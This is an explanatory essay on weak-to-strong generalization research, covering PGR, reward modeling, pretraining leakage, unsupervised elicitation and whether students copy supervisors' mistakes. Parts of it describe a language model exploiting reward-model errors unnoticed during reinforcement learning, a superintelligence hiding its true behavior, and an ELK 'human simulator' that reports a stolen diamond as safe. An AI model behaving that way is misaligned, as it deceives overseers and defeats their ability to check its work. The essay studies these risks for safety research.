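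The field that Burns had hoped to start remained small. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers worked on weak-to-strong generalization. Its entry doesn't list Leike or any of his co-authors on the 2023 paper, so the estimate may miss some of the work at Anthropic. Even 20 is fewer than the original Superalignment team had, although only part of that team worked on generalization.

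Leike became more optimistic about alignment, but mostly for other reasons. In *Alignment is not solved*, which he wrote after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, he said he was more optimistic than he had ever been. He pointed to rates of misbehavior in automated tests, which fell during 2025 even as companies used much more reinforcement learning. He still called aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem, because people could read and understand what models produced at the time but would eventually lose that ability.

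Leike had also changed his view of the first automated alignment researcher. The paper's authors had expected it to be a model too capable to align with RLHF alone. He now expected it to be roughly human-level, with work that alignment researchers could follow because it is in their own field. If he is right, developers may be able to align it without much help from weak-to-strong generalization.

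Leike also wrote in the same post that weak-to-strong generalization is a suitable research problem to give to AI systems, because PGR provides a clear score. He and Kirchner took part in a study that gave the problem to AI agents, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The agents recovered far more of the gap than human researchers had.

Anthropic also gave a reason for choosing this problem that is close to the original plan. Much alignment research is hard to score, and Leike reported little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite considerable effort. If the agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many domains, developers could use it to train automated researchers to judge this harder work. A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), instead studied failures that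 public benchmarks can already measure, such as deception and flattery.

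## Why did others conclude that most of the problem remains?

Burns and colleagues concluded from their own results that "naive RLHF will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work." A reader can accept that a small model teaching a large one resembles people teaching a superintelligence, and still think this is the paper's most important finding.

Jan Leike gave the reasoning in a social media post that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted at length in *AI #43*, a December 2023 issue of a newsletter on AI. Leike wrote that large models generally do better than their weak supervisors, "but not by much". If the supervisors are people, a reward model that learns from their judgments will be only a little better than they are, so it can't reliably reward good behavior that they fail to recognize. Leike concluded that RLHF won't scale. He also called it "great news" that a simple technique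 had improved the results, because this meant that progress was measurable.

So the authors and the pessimists agree about naive RLHF. They differ on how much comfort to take from the rest of the paper.

### Was it surprising that the students won?

Burns and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious why a student should outperform its supervisor at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, replied that he thought it was obvious and was reasonably sure he would have said so in advance.

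Yudkowsky's example was a supervisor whose labels are correct except for random mistakes. If the labels are right 60% of the time, a student that learns them well will give the correct answer a probability of about 60%. The test counts only the answer the student gives the higher probability, so the student could get every question right even though 40% of its training labels were wrong. Yudkowsky added that the size of the improvement was hard to predict.

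The supervisors' real mistakes were not random, so Yudkowsky's example doesn't quite describe the experiment, but it still weakens one argument for optimism. If people with very different views of alignment would all have expected the students to outperform their supervisors, then the fact that they did is little evidence for any of those views. The informative result is how much of the gap the students recovered, which was less than half in most settings with naive fine-tuning.

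Mowshowitz was "underwhelmed". After asking around, he concluded that the results were not impressive and shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction. He still thought the paper was useful, because earlier descriptions of the idea had been very abstract and a concrete example would let other people try something more exciting. He remained deeply skeptical of the approach, but hoped that having a concrete example would help expose its flaws early.

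Press coverage was lukewarm too. SiliconANGLE's *David versus Goliath reimagined* (2023) called the effort promising but the results mixed. MIT Technology Review's reporter wrote that the announcement "heralds no big breakthrough", a line repeated in Slashdot's *OpenAI's In-House Initiative Explores Stopping an AI From Going Rogue*. In the MIT Technology Review article, which is available as AIPressRoom's *Now we know what OpenAI’s superalignment team has been up to*, Pavel Izmailov, who co-wrote the paper, described the students' success as really surprising and positive, but said that GPT-4 had fallen far short of what it could do by itself.

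### Reward modeling did worst

The reward-modeling result probably matters more than the other two for judging whether RLHF will work on superhuman models, because reward modeling is the only one of the three tasks that is part of RLHF. Neither naive fine-tuning nor the confidence loss worked well on that task.

Noise in human preferences doesn't explain why the measured PGR values were consistently so low. The "correct" answers in this setting are the choices of human raters, who sometimes disagree or make mistakes, so no model can score very high. But random errors in an answer key don't by themselves lower PGR. If a fifth of the key is wrong at random, a model that is really right 90% of the time will appear to be right 74% of the time, and one that is really right 70% of the time will appear to be right 62% of the time. Every difference between models shrinks by the same factor, so PGR,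 which is a ratio of two differences, stays the same on average. Noise does make PGR harder to measure precisely.

The paper's opening chart also makes reward modeling look slightly better than it should, because the capability gap between student and supervisor is narrower there. For language and chess, the chart shows GPT-4 learning from a GPT-2-level supervisor, but for reward modeling the student is only a GPT-3.5-level model.

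Burns and colleagues listed the difference between the language and reward-modeling results as a question for future work, and they presented their methods only as proofs of concept. But even as a proof of concept, no method worked well in reward modeling, the setting closest to practice.

### What happens as the student gets stronger

People will not get much smarter while AI systems improve, so the trend that matters most for superalignment is how PGR changes as the student grows and the supervisor stays the same. PGR rose in language tasks but fell in chess.

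The chess result is worrying because accuracy flattened while the ceiling kept rising. If the same happened with human supervisors, they would end up with a model somewhat better than they are at tasks such as spotting dangerous code. Making the model more capable would hardly improve its judgments but would make the code harder to judge. Bootstrapping helped in chess, but Burns and colleagues concluded that naive bootstrapping alone would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

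Longer training may explain at least part of the chess students' worse performance, which would make the difference less worrying. The researchers trained the chess models for five passes through the data without stopping early. They trained the language models for two passes and stopped when agreement with held-out weak labels was best. More training on weak labels gives a student more opportunity to learn the supervisor's mistakes. But training length can't explain all of the paper's poor results, because the reward models trained for only one pass and did worst of all. In that setting, students much stronger than their supervisors often began losing accuracy well before the pass ended, while accuracy typically kept rising when the two models were close in capability.

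Thilo Hagendorff, who works on alignment at the University of Stuttgart, raised a different concern in the MIT Technology Review article: GPT-2 might be too dumb to be a good teacher, since it tends to give nonsensical answers to anything slightly complex. He wanted to know what would happen with GPT-3 instead. If he is right, the experiment could make weak supervision look worse than it is, because human supervisors at least understand the questions.

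The paper's results partly address Hagendorff's point, since better supervisors produced a higher PGR in language and chess. In reward modeling, however, PGR stayed low even when supervisor and student were fairly close in capability, so a better supervisor does not seem to be enough there. Hagendorff also noted that the approach doesn't address a superintelligence that hides its true behavior, but he praised OpenAI for moving from speculation to experiment.

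### Would it help to label only easy questions?

People could avoid giving bad labels by labelling only what they understand. Mowshowitz thought something like this might work, but only if developers were sure that they knew the truthful answer to every training question and that nothing other than truth could explain why they had approved those answers. If even a few errors got in, he expected the model to learn a slightly different concept, such as what the graders think is right. That concept would match the truth on most of the training questions but differ from it on unfamiliar ones. He did not expect such errors to correct themselves, so he was much less hopeful about Leike's proposal to train a strong model on human verdicts in debates.

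In an appendix, Burns and colleagues ran some experiments on what they call easy-to-hard generalization. The model learns from correct labels, but only on easy examples, and then has to handle harder ones.

Chess puzzles suited this because each has an Elo rating, which reflects how difficult people find it. The researchers fine-tuned models on correct answers to easy puzzles, with maximum ratings between 800 and 1300. Fine-tuning generally improved the models' results on the test puzzles overall, and often on those rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or higher, the models did about as well as before or slightly worse.

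This is a bad sign for the hope that reliable labels on easy cases will be enough, because these models had no wrong labels to imitate. The results on language tasks were better. Training on harder examples generally improved accuracy, but large models often performed well after seeing only easy ones. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rank the questions by difficulty, training on the easiest 30% or 50% also seemed to work well. They warned that these rankings might be noisy, which would make generalization look better than it was. For example, GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, although the extra context may have made some of them easier for smaller models.

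### Choosing a method without the answers

No method in the paper worked in all three settings, and the researchers needed correct answers to choose between them. People supervising a superhuman model would have to pick a method on tasks they can check and hope that it also works on tasks they can't. The paper's results are not encouraging, since the best method for language gave no improvement in reward modeling.

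Another problem is that the confidence loss relies on knowing roughly how many of the correct answers are yes. Where one answer was more common than the other, Burns and colleagues randomly dropped examples of it until the two were equal, which requires knowing the correct answers.

For a real safety classifier, the proportion would be unknown and probably far from half. If 1% of the programs in a training set are dangerous, and a human reviewer flags 60% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones, the reviewer will flag 10.5% of all programs. Developers who estimate the proportion from these labels, as the paper suggests for unbalanced data, would set it about ten times too high. The confidence loss would then push the model to treat many safe programs as dangerous. Even the correct proportion would be hard to apply to batches of 32 programs, which would contain an average of only about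 0.3 dangerous programs each.

Knowing the class proportions usually mattered little on the authors' balanced datasets, but they reported negative results with some confidence losses on highly unbalanced data. It is unclear whether the method would work at all on rare events, which include many of the things that safety researchers most want to detect.

### What a PGR of 0.8 leaves over

PGR is easy to misread. MIT Technology Review reported that GPT-4 performed "20% to 70% better than GPT-2" on the language tasks. These figures are probably shares of the performance gap recovered, because a supervisor in the paper's typical range scores about 62%, and a score 70% better than that would be over 105%, which is impossible.

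Even someone who reads PGR correctly may get too favorable an impression from a high value. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 95%. A student with a PGR of 0.8 has recovered 80% of the 35-point gap:

60 + 0.8 × 35 = 88

The student is right 88% of the time and the ceiling model 95% of the time, so the student makes 12 errors per 100 questions, more than twice the ceiling model's 5.

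The comparison gets worse as the strong model improves. With the supervisor still at 60% and PGR still at 0.8, the numbers are:

| Ceiling accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling's errors per 1,000 | Student's errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 50 | 120 |
| 99% | 91.2% | 10 | 88 |
| 99.9% | 91.9% | 1 | 81 |

At a PGR of 0.8, the student makes at most 80% fewer errors than its supervisor. This supervisor makes 400 errors per 1,000 questions, so the student will make at least 80, however capable the underlying model is. For the student to make only twice as many errors as a ceiling model with 99% accuracy, the PGR would have to be about 0.97.

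Whether 80 errors per 1,000 is acceptable depends on what people do with the answers. That rate might be fine for a model whose advice researchers can check in other ways, but it would be much less acceptable for the only safeguard on a system that takes millions of actions. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that high-stakes uses would need extremely high reliability, that strong benchmark performance alone would not provide it, and that even one failure to align a superintelligence could be catastrophic. They thought researchers would also need to understand when and why their methods work.

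### Errors that training seeks out

Average accuracy is especially misleading for a reward model. A test measures how often the reward model is wrong on ordinary answers, but training another model against it changes the answers it scores and favors any that it overrates.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Say that a reward model judges answers perfectly except for one harmful kind, which it scores above everything else, and that this kind makes up 1% of what a language model writes. On a random sample of answers, the reward model will look 99% accurate. If the language model writes one answer, there is a 1% chance that it is harmful. If it writes 100 and developers keep the one with the highest score, the chance is

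1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

because a single harmful answer among the 100 is enough to win. Reinforcement learning can go further than this, since it adjusts the language model to write high-scoring answers more often. The 1% may not stay at 1%.

Reward models have this weakness even when competent people supply the labels. But in that case developers can read the outputs, notice the problem and collect new labels to fix it. In the situation the experiment simulates, human supervisors couldn't recognize many of the remaining errors, so the language model could learn to exploit them without anyone noticing.

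Burns and colleagues did not test this, because they left out the reinforcement learning step and treated the accuracy of the reward model as the goal. They left the test for future work, once researchers had reward models with a high PGR, which their own methods had not produced. The fallbacks in their alignment plan, such as only asking the model questions, would involve less optimization against the reward model's remaining errors but give up much of the appeal of a superhuman reward model.

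## Did the weak labels only draw out what pretraining had already taught?

Many of the 2023 test questions were the kind that people answer well and write about online. SciQ, one of the 22 language datasets, consists of simple science questions, and Burns and colleagues thought it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining text contained similar questions in some form. The strong student had probably trained on many good answers to such questions before it received any weak labels.

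The paper calls this problem pretraining leakage. A superhuman model may not get the same help, because its pretraining data won't contain superhuman answers written by people. It may instead gain its knowledge indirectly, for example through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues suspected that such knowledge would be harder to draw out, which would make their results too optimistic.

The three settings fit this suspicion only partly. PGR was highest on the language tasks, where leakage was most likely, and lowest on ChatGPT preferences, which pretraining text probably covers much less. But the pretraining data also included chess games, all from players with Elo ratings of 1800 or higher, and students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap in chess. The games record what those players did, while solving the puzzles requires finding the best move, so perhaps less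 leaked than it seems. Still, pretraining on examples of skilled people doing something similar was clearly not enough by itself to produce a high PGR.

### What a prompt could do without fine-tuning

Burns and colleagues tested the base models on seven of the language tasks using only a prompt. Each task had a short instruction, such as one telling the model to respond with 1 if the answer to a science question is correct and 0 otherwise. In 5-shot prompting, the prompt also included five examples with correct labels. Most of the models did poorly, but the largest did far better, and with five examples they rivalled, on many of the tasks, models fine-tuned on correct labels.

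One early reader of the paper took this to mean that leakage explained much of the result. If five examples in a prompt close most of the gap, the student hardly needs fine-tuning on the task, and the weak supervisor is only bringing out knowledge already there.

Those five labels were correct, though, and accuracy fell when the researchers replaced them with the weak supervisor's labels. Even so, prompting the largest students with weak labels worked about as well as naively fine-tuning them on weak labels, or better. Only fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than prompting. This is striking because five weak labels contain very little information. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time, about a third of five-label prompts will have more wrong labels than right ones. The largest models probably relied heavily on the human-written instruction.

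PGR doesn't show this, because it measures gains relative to the supervisor's accuracy. In the earlier example, the supervisor scored 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling was 90%, for a PGR of 0.5. If the strong model could already score 70% from an instruction alone, the weak labels added only 5 of the 20 points that correct labels would have. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* by using the strong model's accuracy without any examples as the baseline. They considered this choice important because, in their experiments, a strong model with no training examples could do much better than a trained weak one.

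Burns and colleagues conjectured that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, since prompting should work especially well on tasks that a model predicts are likely to appear in text. If so, the prompting results would make supervision look less necessary than it will be for superhuman models. They left testing this conjecture to later work.

### A test with images

An experiment in the paper's appendix removes this kind of leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labeled the contents of photographs from the ImageNet collection. The students were two DINO models, which had learned from images without any category labels. The researchers left these models unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of their internal features, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs. They tested on another 10,000.

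| DINO student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

So a student can outperform its supervisor on a task that it has never seen anyone do. This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the objection, that the whole effect comes from remembering human answers. But we can't use the experiment to estimate how much leakage raised PGR on the language tasks, because its models, data and training were different.

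People are very good at recognizing objects in photographs. A network that learns to tell images apart will probably separate dogs from trucks even without labels for them. A model's features may not separate large programs that are safe to run from unsafe ones nearly as clearly. A simple classifier on fixed features also has a limited ability to copy AlexNet's mistakes, and this limit, which is unrelated to leakage, may have helped the students.

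### Elicitation was the aim

The optimists can accept most of this, since they never expected the weak labels to teach the student anything new. The paper's subtitle is *Eliciting Strong Capabilities with Weak Supervision*, and Burns and colleagues' announcement described using a small model to "elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities".

The objection then concerns the form that knowledge takes. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text in which people call an answer right or wrong, so it had practice at making the judgment the researchers wanted. A model that learns to program by reinforcement learning might avoid security holes out of something more like habit. It might never form a clear concept of unsafe code that a few thousand weak labels could elicit, or it might form one that is much harder to elicit.

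Both sides can therefore agree that the weak labels elicited existing knowledge. They disagree about whether elicitation will still work when nobody has written the answers down. Of the 2023 experiments, only the one with images tests this at all directly.

### Correct labels for easy questions

If labels mainly show a model what people want, correct labels for a few easy questions should be enough, even when the model will face much harder ones. Burns and colleagues tested this and got mixed results. Easy chess puzzles did not help with the hardest ones, but large models often did well on language tasks after seeing only easy questions.

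Hase and colleagues were more successful in a larger study of openly available models, mainly Llama 2 70B. Their questions came from grade-school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, arithmetic word problems, and trivia that requires combining several facts. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They gave each model either easy or hard examples, up to ten in a prompt or 160 for training, and then tested it only on hard questions.

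They scored the results with a relative of PGR:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is accuracy on the hard test after training on easy examples, hard examples or none. The result was usually between 70% and 100%. Training on even third-grade science questions helped with college-level ones, although in one comparison the result was 57% with third-grade examples and 74% with eighth-grade ones.

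Ten grade-school science questions can't teach college physics, so Hase and colleagues concluded that the questions were drawing out knowledge the model already had. The questions apparently did more than show the model the answer format, because accuracy depended on the questions' difficulty even when the format stayed the same.

But a stronger form of the leakage objection applies to this study. Hase and colleagues could not check whether the models had seen the actual test questions during pretraining, so the models may have memorized some of the hard answers. They also needed questions with reliable answers, which excludes unsolved scientific problems and most of the problems superalignment is meant to address.

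### Doing without outside labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) removed the supervisor in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their team, which included Burns and Leike, describes the approach as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervision.

In their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, a base model labels a set of questions itself and looks for labels that fit together. It scores a whole set of labels like this:

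score = α × (predictability) − (contradictions)

Predictability is the sum, over all the labels in the set, of the log probability the model gives each label when it sees all the others. Contradictions are pairs of labels that can't both be right, such as labels that mark two different answers to the same math problem as correct. The weight α balances the two.

The search typically starts with eight random labels. At each step, the program picks a question, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score goes up. Occasionally, mostly early on, it keeps a change that lowers the score so that it can recover from a bad start. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

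| Task | Accuracy after training on outside labels | Accuracy after training on the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The outside labels were correct in every row except the third, where they came from crowd workers. Wen and colleagues write that the numbers at first seemed too good to be true. The researchers repeated the experiment with a copy of the data that contained no labels, and a coauthor replicated the findings with separate code and a different model.

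They also tried the method on a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained one reward model on the base model's own labels for 5,000 pairs of answers and another on production-quality human labels, then used each to train an assistant. The two assistants got similar scores on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. However, another Anthropic reward model scored them, so human preferences probably still shaped the test.

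Leakage is hard to exclude here too. Wen and colleagues point out that the Llama base models performed at or near chance on the first three tasks when given only an instruction, which would be odd if they had memorized the benchmarks. This is limited evidence, because a model that had been trained on the answers but didn't recognize the task from the prompt would also fail at first and then do well after elicitation. The Claude experiment is better evidence against leakage, because its assistant-training data was not in the model's pretraining text.

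The blog task comes closest to a superhuman ability, since five human annotators averaged only 60% on it. But bloggers often give their names or mention their gender, so a model can learn from ordinary text how men and women tend to write. The model used this information better than the annotators did, but the information was available in text, so we can learn little from the result about knowledge that never appears there.

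Wen and colleagues also designed a task that their method was bound to fail. In each pair of poems, they preferred the one that mentioned the sun, but they told the model only to judge which poem was better. The model did no better than chance because its idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. Outside labels, even poor ones, could have conveyed that preference.

This failure also occurs with less artificial preferences. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several similar methods, including one that needs less compute and whose labels are often about as accurate as those from Internal Coherence Maximization. Most methods sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, although the prompt asked whether they were true. When the researchers mixed math solutions with political opinions,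 one method marked every liberal opinion as correct. Methods trained on easy questions with correct labels were not reliable either. Canavan and colleagues warn that standard benchmarks probably make such methods look better than they would be in real use.

They did not test weak-to-strong methods. In principle, weak labels should help with this problem because they carry some information about which concept people mean, but only if the supervisor's mistakes don't follow the wrong concept. A supervisor that is right about 60% of political statements could steer a student towards truth if its errors were spread evenly. If most of its errors came from favoring its own political side, its labels might match political leaning better than they match truth.

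### How much pretraining does the effect need?

Two papers from May 2026 study the role of pretraining directly. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with students saved at many points during pretraining. The students were 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, both openly available models, and the supervisors were one-billion-parameter models. The tasks were to choose the more helpful or the more harmless of two answers.

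Students from early in pretraining failed to beat their supervisors. Later ones beat them by a margin that grew and then levelled off. For Pythia, roughly the first 15 saved versions failed. These cover only about the first 3% of pretraining, because Pythia's developers saved versions much more often at the start.

This shows that the students needed pretraining, which is hardly surprising, since a large network that has barely begun pretraining knows almost nothing and is strong only in size. The experiment also can't separate the effect of having read people's judgments about helpfulness from the effect of having learned generally useful features of language, because both increase as pretraining goes on.

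Yao and colleagues found that a student did better when a linear probe trained on correct labels could extract the right answers from the pretrained model's internal activity. Over the first 50 versions of the pretrained model, probe accuracy accounted for 44 to 90% of the variation in student accuracy, depending on the model and task, while pretraining loss accounted for 26 to 45%. This fits the idea that weak labels work when the wanted concept is already easy to find in the pretrained model. But the students were also simple classifiers on top of a frozen model, trained on weak labels instead of correct ones, so some of the correlation comes from their similarity to the probes.

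They also proved a version of the result in a simplified mathematical model, where the task is represented by a direction in a high-dimensional space that the student has to learn. A student that starts in a random direction makes no progress, even with correct labels. Pretraining starts the student close enough to the right direction that weak labels can move it closer, until the supervisor's systematic errors stop further progress. In simulations, a student whose starting direction had a correlation of 0.1 with the right one never beat its supervisor, while students that started at 0.7 or above soon did. Yao and colleagues chose a kind of task known to be hard to learn from scratch, so the theorem partly assumes the need for pretraining. They acknowledge that students can beat their supervisors without pretraining in some other theoretical settings, and they limit their claim to language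 models.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what weak labels can add when pretraining has taught the student only part of what it needs. In their mathematical model, the student is a small neural network that handles several tasks. Pretraining has narrowed the possibilities to a limited region that contains the right feature for each task, but it hasn't identified that feature within the region. A weak supervisor that specializes in one task then labels examples for that task.

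They proved that the student can find the feature, and that the number of examples it needs depends on the size of the region rather than the whole space. If the region has s dimensions, the student needs about s^1.5 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 100 dimensions, that is about 1,000 examples. If the whole space has 10,000 dimensions, a learner that doesn't know the region would need at least about 10,000.

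On this account, pretraining narrows the search and the weak labels supply the rest of the information, so "only drawing out" what pretraining taught is not quite the right description. The student can also keep what it learned about other tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels can make it forget tasks with similar features. That comparison somewhat favors the weak-to-strong method, because its student also trains on examples of its own that lie almost entirely in the relevant region, while ordinary fine-tuning uses examples from the whole space.

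Awano and Suzuki tested their theory only on synthetic data, and they assume the pretrained knowledge instead of deriving it from pretraining. Their theorem also applies only when the supervisor is fairly accurate, and it guarantees only that the student's error on the target feature will fall to about the size of the supervisor's. It explains how a student can learn a task efficiently from a weaker model without losing its other abilities, but it does not prove that the student will outperform the supervisor on that task.

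## Would a stronger model copy its supervisors' mistakes?

Pretraining could also work against weak supervision. A model pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing has learned a lot about how people think, including where they go wrong. Developers who train it on human labels want it to give the right answer, but it could instead learn to predict what a person would say. These answers are usually the same when people can judge the question, but may be very different when the task involves a million lines of code that nobody understands.

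Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency. GPT-4 was trained extensively to predict what people write, which required little knowledge of the errors a much smaller language model makes. Copying the supervisor may therefore have been harder for GPT-4 than copying people will be for a superhuman model. If so, the 2023 results are too optimistic.

### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu raised this worry before the experiment, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan and carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might involve tampering with the camera. The system would have to represent the tampering somewhere to predict the footage correctly,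 but the footage would look fine.

The developers could add what Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to answer confidently, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. This training could produce either a "direct translator", which puts what the model has worked out about the diamond into human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the footage would believe and answers with that. If a thief has taken the diamond and rigged the camera, the direct translator will answer that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator will answer that it is safe.

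If people label every training case correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator both fit the labels perfectly, and training favors neither. If people make mistakes, training favors the human simulator. Suppose they label 10,000 cases and get 5% of them wrong. A perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator fails to match 500. Collecting more labels of the same quality increases the difference.

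Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they only needed to show that training might produce the human simulator. They did not argue that it usually would.

### Why would a student not imitate?

The alignment researcher Abram Demski (2025) described the same problem in terms of Bayesian learning, in a post also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*. A Bayesian learner starts with many hypotheses and shifts its belief towards the ones that best predict the data. If the strong model can represent everything the weak model can, one of its hypotheses should be that the weak model wrote the labels. This hypothesis predicts the labels better than the truth does, so with enough data the strong model should settle on it. This makes it puzzling that the 2023 students did better than their supervisors.

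Demski argues, in part, that a student can have all of the weak model's hypotheses and still be unable to imitate it. Suppose a weak model gives a 50% chance to a coin always landing heads and a 50% chance to it always landing tails. Labels drawn one at a time from this model will be a random mixture of heads and tails. A stronger model might contain both hypotheses, along with others, but none that predicts a random mixture. Demski compares this to video game emulators, which need much more powerful hardware than the old consoles they imitate. A commenter thought the example unfair because a teacher with those two hypotheses would produce all heads or all tails. Demski concedes that drawing the labels separately is a drastic simplification.

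If this is right, a somewhat stronger student may fail to imitate its supervisor, but a vastly stronger one should be able to. Demski expects weak-to-strong generalization to break down eventually as the gap between student and supervisor grows, and notes that human students often learn to guess what the teacher wants to hear even when they aren't far ahead of the teacher.

Demski also points out that imitation should be easier if the student's pretraining data contains a lot of text from the weak model. Recent models were probably trained on far more AI-written text than GPT-4 was, so they may be better at copying a small model than the 2023 students were.

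As a remedy, Demski suggests limiting the total influence of the weak labels on the student. Suppose the student starts out favoring the truth over imitation by 1,000 to 1, and each mistake in the labels doubles the odds in favor of imitation. Ten mistakes put imitation ahead, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But if the first mistake multiplies the odds by 2, the second by √2, the third by the fourth root of 2, and so on, all the mistakes combined can never multiply them by more than 4. The truth stays ahead by at least 250 to 1, however many labels there are.

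Demski leaves the formal details open. Someone would still have to set the limit on influence without knowing how good the labels are, and setting it too low would stop the student from learning the task. Demski also doesn't think the proposal offers any more hope of superhuman performance.

### How much the 2023 students copied

Burns and colleagues measured imitation by counting how often the student and its supervisor gave the same answer on the test. With naive fine-tuning, this agreement was consistently high and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student that got everything right would agree with its supervisor only where the supervisor was right, so agreement above the supervisor's accuracy means the student has copied some mistakes.

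For example, suppose a supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Its student gives the same answer on 665 of those 700 and on 180 of the 300 that the supervisor got wrong, so they agree on 845 questions, well above the 700 on which a perfect student would agree with the supervisor. The student corrects 120 of the supervisor's mistakes and adds 35 of its own. It scores 78.5% to the supervisor's 70%, which shows that a student can have a positive PGR even if it copies most of its supervisor's mistakes.

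The confidence loss reduced students' agreement with their supervisors, mainly because the students copied fewer mistakes. In a handful of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, so the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on. On yes-or-no questions, this happens only when the student copies fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

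The most hopeful result is that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. They had more than enough capacity to match the supervisor, and the researchers trained them to do so without stopping early in this comparison. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may be bad at fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuned on limited data. Researchers had already found that students in ordinary teacher-student training often fail to match their teachers' predictions, even when they have the capacity.

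This result partly overlaps with the accuracy scores, though. On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is right, so copying fewer mistakes means being more accurate on the questions the supervisor got wrong. The result also shows that the larger students' extra capacity did not go into imitation. That is reassuring about students with no prior training in predicting their supervisor, but it is much weaker evidence about a model whose whole pretraining consisted of predicting people.

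The students did imitate their supervisors more as training went on. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, this often lowered the student's accuracy even within a single pass through the data. Models usually overfit by memorizing examples they have seen repeatedly, but these students were seeing each example for the first time, so they must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new questions. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar sequence in a theoretical analysis of two small networks. With plenty of data, the student corrects labels early on, but too much training can then make it worse.

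Stopping each student at its best point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 in the language tasks. With a supervisor at 62% and a ceiling at 90%, 15 points of PGR equal about four percentage points of accuracy. In reward modeling, where the gap between supervisor and ceiling was at most 12 points, the lost accuracy was about half a point or less. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

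Stopping training when the student agreed best with held-out weak labels requires no correct answers, but it recovered only about a third of the lost performance on language tasks. Training with the confidence loss helped more. For the largest gaps between supervisor and student, it reduced the advantage of stopping by correct labels over stopping by weak ones from about 15 points of PGR to about 5.

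The larger students overfitted more but ended up copying fewer mistakes, probably because they had gained more accuracy before they began to overfit. A large student can be far more accurate than its supervisor early in training, lose some of that lead, and still finish ahead of a small student that never did much better than its supervisor.

### When copying is easy

To see what would happen if imitation were easy, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to the end of every question, as either "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same text with "incorrect". The student could then match the labels perfectly by repeating one word.

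With naive fine-tuning, average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, which is too close to zero to distinguish from no gain, although a few tasks still improved somewhat. The student had probably learned to repeat the supervisor's answers before the loss reached full strength, after which the loss would have reinforced the copying.

This is an extreme case, since people supervising a superhuman model wouldn't write their answers into its questions, and the model would have to predict them. But a model that is very good at predicting people could come close to this case, and the best method from 2023 would then give little protection against copying their mistakes.

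Canavan and colleagues found that models are also sensitive to human opinions without any training on weak labels. They asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two solutions to a math problem was correct, and added a line with the answer "a professor" had suggested. They chose the professor's answer at random from the two, so the line contained no useful information. Most of the elicitation methods they tested lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they instead added extra punctuation to one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy. They suspect that a person's opinion stands out to the model much more than punctuation does. A method that picks up whatever stands out could easily find what people believe instead of what is true.

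### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Another set of experiments in the 2023 paper's appendix separates the number of mistakes a supervisor makes from how predictable they are. The researchers took the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for questions in SciQ, the science dataset. They trained simple classifiers on some of these features to act as supervisors and gave the student all the features, so it could reproduce anything its supervisor did.

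In this setup, the students barely improved on their supervisors and copied many of their mistakes. The researchers then flipped correct labels at random until the error rate matched that of the supervisors' labels. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels themselves.

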